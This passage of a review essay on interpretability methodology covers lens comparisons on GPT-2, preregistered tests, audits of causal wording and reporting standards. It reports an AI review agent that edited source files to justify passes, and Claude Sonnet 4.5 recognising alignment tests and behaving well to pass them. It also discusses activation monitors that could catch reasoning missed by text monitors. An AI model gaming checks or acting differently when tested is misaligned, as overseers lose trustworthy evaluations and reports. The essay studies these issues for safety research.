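But the score has little to do with claims about the J-lens in larger models. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against treating the J-lens's output as a next-token prediction. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the J-lens was the worst of three lenses at next-token prediction on Sonnet 4.5, so the GPT-2 result agrees with the original work on this measure. Belrose and colleagues note that the logit lens also works better on GPT-2 than on some other models.

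A second comparison counts more against the J-lens, because it tested predictions of later tokens and the J-lens averages over effects on later tokens. At layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the J-lens did worse than the logit lens by 8 to 9 nats on the tokens one to five places further on, which means it gave them probabilities about 3,000 to 8,000 times lower. On GPT-2 medium the gap was smaller at every distance, but it grew with distance, from 5.0 to 7.3 nats. The researcher thought this growth showed that the problem got worse with scale, but two sizes of one model are weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

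The J-lens may also be poorly fitted. Leaving the first 32 positions of each sequence out of the fit improved its average rank in the early layers from about 8,300 to about 400. It still did worse than the other lens everywhere, but since one setting changed the rank about twentyfold, others might matter too. And the relation between the two lenses may differ in larger models. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (2026) computed the same token-level score from each lens in models with 20 and 35 billion parameters, and found correlations of only 0.32 to 0.60.

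This result is a stress test that found a case where the method fails. It counts against using a J-lens fitted this way to predict tokens in small GPT-2 models, and against any claim that the Jacobian correction improves readings in every transformer. It has little bearing on the claims about Claude, which rest on intermediate words that Claude does not output and on swaps, neither of which the experiment measured. A more relevant test would take one family of models at many sizes, use two-step questions that each model answers correctly, and record how often each lens finds the intermediate word and how often it shows that word when it shouldn't.

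### How word frequency produced a false win

The same researcher then kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's matrix, and the J-lens won at 7 of 11 layers. The win was spurious, because only nine different tokens ranked first across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces. The surviving entries mostly reflected two dimensions in which GPT-2's activations are known to be abnormally large.

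A readout can get a good median rank by listing common filler tokens, even if it contains no information about the model's activations. For example, a readout could ignore the prompt and always list the vocabulary from the most common token to the least. If the model's preferred next token is among the 40 most common on just over half of the prompts, this readout has a median rank of 40 or better, which beats a lens with a median rank in the thousands.

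Both lenses also add the same token-specific constant to each token's score, and these constants correlated at 0.66 with the logarithm of token frequency. Removing them made both lenses much worse. At the earliest layer, the logit lens's rank went from 43 to 910 and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992, in a vocabulary of about 50,000. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at every layer, so frequency explains the false win but not the J-lens's worse result in the original comparison.

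A simple control, scoring each reading against the next token of a different prompt, would expose this kind of win automatically. A lens that extracts something from the activation should score much worse on the mismatched pairs, while a list of common words will score about the same.

### Two predictions that failed in public

Another independent researcher proposed that a feature is present in the residual stream if and only if the model needs it to predict the next token. For two of seven kinds of data, the researcher put predictions in a public repository in late May 2026, before training the models. In June, the researcher reported that both predictions of absence had failed.

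In one experiment, a transformer with 2 million parameters learned to continue paths through mazes. Choosing the next step requires the current cell and the goal, but not the starting cell, so the hypothesis implied that the starting cell should be missing from the model's activations late in the path. The researcher predicted that a probe for it would score at most 0.10 higher on the trained model than on an untrained one. The probe scored 0.20 on the trained model and 0.05 on the untrained one, a gap of 0.15. In the other experiment, on logs from a NASA web server, the feature that should have been absent was the number of large responses so far in a session. The gap was 0.29, and still 0.22 after the researcher allowed for position in the session.

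These are real tests, and the hypothesis failed them. The claim was about what is present, which a probe measures fairly directly, and the threshold, the untrained control and the new data were all in place. Nor does it matter how many features the probe would have missed, because it found something that was supposed to be absent. (A further prediction failed the other way round: a distance in the maze should have been present, and the probe didn't find it. That failure is weaker evidence, since the probe may have missed it.)

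The main remaining uncertainty is the assumption that the starting cell is useless for prediction. If it helps a little, the maze result refutes the researcher's analysis of mazes but not the general hypothesis. The researcher adjusted for position after seeing the result, but the adjustment could only have helped the hypothesis, and the result still contradicted it.

After the maze result, the researcher proposed that attention carries input tokens forward whether or not they are useful. If so, the size of a session's first request should be decodable from the server-log model, and it was, with a gap of 0.17 against a threshold of 0.10. The researcher counts two successes for the idea, but the idea came from the maze result, so only the server-log result tests it. That test is not severe, because almost any account allows attention to copy tokens. The researcher gave the idea about a 40%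 chance of surviving the next serious attempt to refute it.

All seven models were tiny, with at most 13 million parameters. The maze result is still a concrete example of the worry about France, that a model can keep information its next prediction apparently doesn't need.

### A registered hypothesis about lenses that its test could not settle

Two of the hypotheses that Kadu and colleagues registered failed. One predicted that activations viewed through a logit lens or tuned lens would contain distinctive directions that single patches give little evidence about. For the hypothesis to succeed, the effect had to be larger than in matched controls and appear consistently across several combinations of model and task.

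They used substitutes for both of the tools they had named. They replaced the logit lens with a method that applies the unembedding matrix to the outputs of attention layers, after a rescaling of their own, instead of to the residual stream. They replaced the tuned lens with a linear approximation to that first substitute, fitted on a single run and reused for the others. They also tested only one combination of model and task, GPT-2 small on indirect objects, so no result could have met their criterion.

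"Failed" is therefore accurate as a record but misleading as evidence, because a test that can't be passed is uninformative. *Natural Ungrokking*'s term "unscoreable" would describe the result better. Kadu and colleagues correctly conclude that the result shows neither that such effects are absent nor that any representation stands out.

In all 12 runs, single patching gave less evidence about the weakest direction in the logit-lens substitute than about the weakest direction in a random projection. The same was true of the raw activations in all 12 runs, so the effect isn't specific to lenses. The control was also one fixed random projection, reused in every run. Under the ranking rule for null models, a single null can't give a p-value below 1/2, however many runs share it, so Kadu and colleagues are right to call these comparisons descriptive.

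They planned their replication on the indirect-object circuit more carefully. Before running any new prompt, they froze the plan, prompts and analysis code, and sealed an empty folder for the results. They also set conditions the experiment had to meet to count. For example, the code had to reproduce an earlier set of readings to within 0.0001 logits, and the effects had to be clearly larger than numerical noise. Because the comparison with control heads did not meet the noise condition, they counted it as unresolved rather than as evidence for or against the claim.

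### Two objections to preregistration

The proposal is to preregister only the test that comes after the exploration, and to label the exploration as such. Registering everything would invite the common complaint that preregistration slows discovery. Most discoveries about transformers began with someone trying things out, and a plan written too early can commit a researcher to a bad measure. Registering the later test requires only a short file in a public repository. *Natural Ungrokking* allowed changes after registration, as dated amendments to a frozen document.

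Fixed thresholds can help discovery. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) credits them with three of its project's most useful results, because a claim that missed its threshold had clearly failed and nobody could quietly restate it in a weaker form. This is one project's assessment of itself, but in the maze experiment, too, the failure forced a new idea within days.

Registering a prediction in advance is easy to fake because the models are public and the runs take minutes, so anyone can do the experiment privately and register the prediction afterwards. Kadu and colleagues admit that for one of their comparisons, the registration and the results entered the version history together, so nobody can check which came first. Researchers can make cheating harder by having someone else write the test prompts or by registering predictions about an unreleased model.

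The other objection is that researchers don't need to preregister a hypothesis when the pattern is overwhelming. Mayo partly agrees. She argues that researchers can sometimes test a claim stringently with the same data that suggested it, and that stating a hypothesis in advance doesn't remove bias. If an effect is too large to have come from searching through layers and word lists, chance is not a serious explanation.

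A large effect doesn't rule out a rival mechanism, however. Eftekharizadeh's cue directions fitted the activations almost perfectly, yet editing along them had hardly any effect. A pattern can also fit perfectly only in the data that suggested it. Mayo retells the philosopher C. S. Peirce's story of a Dr Playfair, who found a formula linking the specific gravities of three forms of carbon to carbon's atomic weight. When he extended it to other elements, half of the cases fitted only after he modified the formula.

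If the pattern really is overwhelming, it should easily pass a registered repeat. The researcher writes down the prediction and the control, then draws fifty new prompts and runs them, which takes an afternoon on an open model.

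## How papers word their claims and what they should report

A single verb can change what a paper claims. "France is decodable at layer 20" and "layer 20 encodes France" may describe the same probe result, but many readers will take the second to mean that the model uses that information. Two 2026 audits examined how often papers claim more than their methods can show.

### Two audits of published claims

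Lin and Liu examined ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing, and causal abstraction, which matches a network to a higher-level algorithm. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions. Six discussed them in part, and four didn't state any. Three partly checked how sensitive their conclusions were, but none included a test that could have refuted an assumption.

More importantly, they found that five of the ten papers offered a validation score, such as the share of a model's performance that a circuit reproduces, as support for a causal claim without separately stating an identification assumption. Three others did so in part. A validation score records what happened when researchers intervened, while an identification assumption explains why that result points to one mechanism and not another. The remaining two papers kept the score and the assumption separate, and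 both (one by Makelov and colleagues) set out to show how such scores can mislead.

Unstated assumptions make later corrections harder to apply. Lin and Liu give the example of sparse autoencoder papers that treated the autoencoders' features as the model's basic units. Patrick Leask and colleagues later trained autoencoders of different sizes on the same model and found that about a third of the features in a larger one were missing from a smaller one. If the earlier papers had stated the assumption, readers could have seen at once which of those papers' claims this result called into question.

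Ten papers can't show how common the problem is. Lin and Liu chose them deliberately rather than at random, and one person coded them. Even if ten randomly chosen papers all lacked such a section, the share of all papers that have one could still be as high as 26% (the upper 95% confidence limit).

The extension to 30 papers adds less evidence than it seems to. Two people coded each paper from its title, abstract and details such as venue, and neither recorded a dedicated section in any of them. They couldn't see the papers' sections from this material, so the result would have been 0 out of 30 almost regardless of what the papers contained. Either 19 or 26 of the papers substituted a validation score for an assumption, depending on which coder's judgment is used where the two disagreed.

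The coders also disagreed a good deal. On whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, they gave the same answer for 57% of papers, where chance alone would produce about 42%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect agreement:

κ = (0.57 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) ≈ 0.26

Lin and Liu argue that this low agreement supports their case, because it suggests that papers don't state their assumptions clearly enough for readers to recognise them. But it could equally mean that the coding rules were vague, and Lin and Liu would presumably have treated high agreement as support too.

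In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers. They placed each claim on Pearl's ladder twice, once for what the method can establish and once for what the wording asserts. A linear probe reaches the first rung, but they place "encodes" on the third, a gap of two rungs. Patching reaches the second rung, but they place "the circuit" on the third because it suggests that only one circuit exists.

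Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 53.5% had a gap (95% interval about 44% to 63%). Most gaps were one rung, and 12.4% of claims had a gap of two. The rate was almost the same in abstracts (53.3%) as elsewhere (52.9%), so the lack of space in abstracts doesn't explain the strong wording. The average rate was 64% for papers on circuit discovery and 35% for applied work.

These rates depend heavily on how one interprets ordinary words. Under the codebook, "may encode" scored the same as "encodes", and "the circuit" sometimes means only "the circuit we found". When Joshi and colleagues reclassified 12 claims whose gaps depended on such conventions, the overall rate fell to 47%. In the pilot's checklist for authors, however, "X encodes Y" counts as a claim of association, so a probing paper that used the word would have a two-rung gap under the codebook and none under the checklist.

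Language models did most of the annotation. Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and scored the claims under human oversight, and then seven models, including Opus 4.5 again, scored the same claims from a fixed prompt. The share of claims with a gap ranged from 34% for DeepSeek V3 to 66% for Mistral Large. Opus 4.5 found a gap in 42% on this second pass, nearly 12 points below its first result. Agreement on how strongly the claims were worded fell below the threshold the team had set beforehand. Agreement between models is also weak evidence of accuracy, since they learned from overlapping text. Of the 43 claims the team checked against the original papers, 84% needed no correction.

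The two audits make it likely that many papers use causal language too freely, but neither gives a reliable rate. A finding can also be right even if its wording goes beyond the evidence. In one of the papers that Joshi and colleagues used to calibrate their scores, the wording went up to two rungs beyond the method, yet several groups had replicated the findings. Joshi and colleagues also name two papers whose wording fits their evidence well. Both mostly use verbs for what a method does, as in "probes fail to generalise", and avoid verbs for what the model does internally.

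### What the proposals ask of an author

Lin and Liu's remedy mainly requires more writing. An author would state in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, name the strategy that supports it. A numbered section would list the assumptions and the reasons to believe each one. For each core assumption, the author would provide a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a description of what finding would count against it. The author would also explain how the conclusions change if the assumptions fail.

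For a France swap, one entry might read, "We assume that the swap does not edit Paris directly. If swapping the capitals works equally well at the same layers, we can claim only that this direction affects the answer." These two sentences would give a reviewer something specific to ask about. Authors might write boilerplate instead, so Lin and Liu would tell reviewers to look for real assumptions and ways to refute them. Their rule also lets authors skip the procedure if they describe their results without causal language, which would often be an improvement.

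Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, want reviewing to continue after publication. They begin with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how a network performs the same task. A third paper later showed that each was partly right. On the public platform they propose, an author would break a paper into separate claims and link each one to the plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If someone refuted an assumption, everyone following any claim that depends on it would receive an alert. For example, evidence that the France and Paris vectors overlap would weaken the claim "the model uses France" but would not change the swap result.

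They also suggest grading claims by degree. For the claim that a circuit has no unnecessary parts, they sketch a system that combines several kinds of evidence into a score between 0 and 1, with cut-offs from 0.95 down to 0.60 and letter grades from A to E. The platform has no users yet, and the grading system is only an outline. They built a small tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten guidelines. A toy explanation of the indirect-object circuit met eight but failed to report multiple random seeds or to explore ties when removing parts. The tool checks only the text, so an author could pass by falsely saying that a control worked.

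In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) ask researchers for a plan, a report, the code and data, and a walkthrough that someone else could follow. Their AI agent checks whether the claims match the evidence, repeats the experiments, and tests whether the findings hold for a new model or new data. They tried it on 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI research agents and 10 by people.

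More than 90% of these had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence. The standard was strict, since an item passed only if the agent passed it in all three runs. Some failures were as ordinary as a missing software package, but others were serious. One AI-written report said its evidence "strongly supports" a circuit that retained −4.2% of the original performance. Another reported a correlation of 0.66 without mentioning that the code had used only the first 20 examples, so readers could not have found the mistake from the report alone. The correlation on the full dataset was 0.72.

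The agent caught 67 of the 87 failures that human reviewers identified and flagged 51 others. Some disagreements were minor, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. When Bai and colleagues stopped the agent from running code, its agreement with the reviewers fell from over 80% to about 45%. The reviewers were three of the paper's authors, with one assigned to each output. In early runs, the agent sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, so automated reviewers evidently need supervision too.

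Rerunning an experiment mostly checks whether the reported number is right and leaves its interpretation open. For example, a successful rerun of the France swap wouldn't settle whether the model looks up a capital or adds up associations.

The Mechanistic Validity project asks for the most new evidence. Its page *Verdicts* sets out five levels, each of which adds requirements to the one before:

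| Verdict | What the author has to add |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A claim precise enough to be wrong, and at least one measurement |
| Causally suggestive | Disrupting the mechanism changes the behaviour more than disrupting a random control of the same size |
| Mechanistically supported | The mechanism can reproduce the behaviour with little else, the effect is specific to that behaviour, and the result replicates |
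| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new prompts or another model size |
| Validated (within scope) | The function of every component, a new quantitative prediction that came true, and tested limits |

The verdicts "disconfirmed" and "underdetermined" are outside this order. The first applies when evidence contradicts the claim, and the second when several explanations fit about equally well. For example, "underdetermined" would suit a lens reading of "France" that is nearly as likely under the association account as under the two-step account. The weakest type of evidence sets the level, so an impressive intervention can't make up for an unreliable measurement. Authors would also state their strongest and weakest evidence, the main gap and the scope of the claim.

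The project's *Case Studies* applies these levels to published work. It rates as "triangulated" the claim that induction heads explain copying, which is narrower than the claim that they produce most in-context learning. It rates the indirect-object circuit only "causally suggestive", partly because the circuit's headline score of 87% depends on ablating with average activations and falls below 50% with other methods. It rates probing results without an intervention no higher than "proposed".

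The levels leave room for judgement. *Verdicts* gives the greater-than circuit and the heads that suppress copying as examples of "mechanistically supported", but *Case Studies* puts both one level lower. If the project's own pages are inconsistent, grades that authors give their own work will be more so. The statement of the main gap is therefore probably more useful than the label, because other researchers can use it to choose which experiment to run next.

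### Whether a useful tool needs a proven mechanism

One entry in *Case Studies*, on a method that rewrites facts by editing a model's weights, says that a tool can work for the wrong reasons. The edits have strong effects, but the explanation of where the model stores the facts is weak. Someone who needs the tool might reasonably ask why the explanation matters.

Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) make a good case for this attitude in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Their team at Google DeepMind gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and turned to problems whose solution would directly help make advanced AI safe. Their leading example comes from Anthropic, which ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and was choosing the most ethical action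 to pass them. When interpretability researchers subtracted a vector associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The auditors learned from this that the 0% was misleading, and they didn't need to find the circuit the model uses to recognise tests.

Practical tasks can also be harsher tests than the measures mechanistic researchers choose. Nanda and colleagues spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found versions that reconstructed activations more accurately, but could not say what the improvement meant. They learned more from testing the prediction that classifiers built on sparse features would generalize better to unfamiliar data. That prediction turned out to be mostly false.

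Limited time is another argument for the pragmatic approach. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has moved from its long-term aim of fully understanding networks to work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. A monitor that reads activations could help now, while a complete account of the mechanism might arrive after the company has replaced the model.

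Simple components can be enough for monitoring and auditing models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons in open-weight models generally detect harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than trained classifiers. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. An auditor can confirm such a behaviour by prompting the model, even if the explanation of the neuron that led to it is wrong.

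Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task matters only if there is reason to expect it to carry over to the real one. For example, the 8% estimates what Sonnet 4.5 would do outside a test only if the vector removed the model's recognition of tests and little else. If subtracting the vector also made the model less cautious, the edit itself would have caused some of the misbehaviour. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly endorses the pragmatic approach, cites Goodhart's law to warn that the harder researchers optimise a proxy task, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal it was meant to track.

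The reply is right about transfer, but it doesn't show that every tool needs a proven mechanism. A good record across many varied models and prompts is also a reason to expect a tool to work on the next one. Evidence about the mechanism matters most when no such record exists, as is the case for safety researchers studying new types of model, very rare behaviours, or models that act differently when they detect a test.

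Some practical questions are about causes. Lindsey points out that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, or which factors drove its decision. Researchers can't learn this from a tool that only predicts misbehaviour. Those who only need a working tool can still report its effect accurately by writing "subtracting this vector raised the rate from 0% to 8%" instead of "we switched off the model's awareness of being tested".

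### One finding at four strengths

Suppose a researcher sees "France" in a lens reading at layer 20 on the champagne prompt, and finds that swapping France for Italy there changes "Paris" to "Rome". A paper could describe this in at least four ways.

The weakest claim is "France is decodable from the activations at layer 20." It requires a lens or probe reading, with the usual controls of other countries and matched prompts. A fitted probe must also be tested on new prompts and compared with one trained on random labels. The claim doesn't require the swap.

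A stronger version is "Replacing the France direction with the Italy direction at layer 20 changes the answer from Paris to Rome." To support it, the researcher needs to make the swap and show that edits of the same size in control directions don't produce "Rome". The researcher should also report how many prompts were tried and the share on which the swap worked. The claim doesn't depend on why the edit works, so it remains true even if the edit changes Paris directly. With those controls, it is the strongest claim the two results support.

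The third is "The answer depends on a representation of France at layer 20 that is separate from the representation of Paris." To support this, the researcher would need to show that swapping the capitals at the same layer does little, and that the France swap still works when the Paris component stays at its normal value. The France swap should also change answers about the country's language.

The fourth is "The model answers by working out France and then looking up its capital." This needs all the evidence for the third, plus evidence about the steps on either side. The researcher would have to identify the parts that turn champagne into France and the later parts that take France as input and produce Paris, and show that they do so on an unedited run. A prediction made in advance should hold on new prompts, including some the model is unlikely to have memorised. Calling this "the mechanism"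 would also require evidence that no parallel route, such as adding up associations, contributes to the answer.
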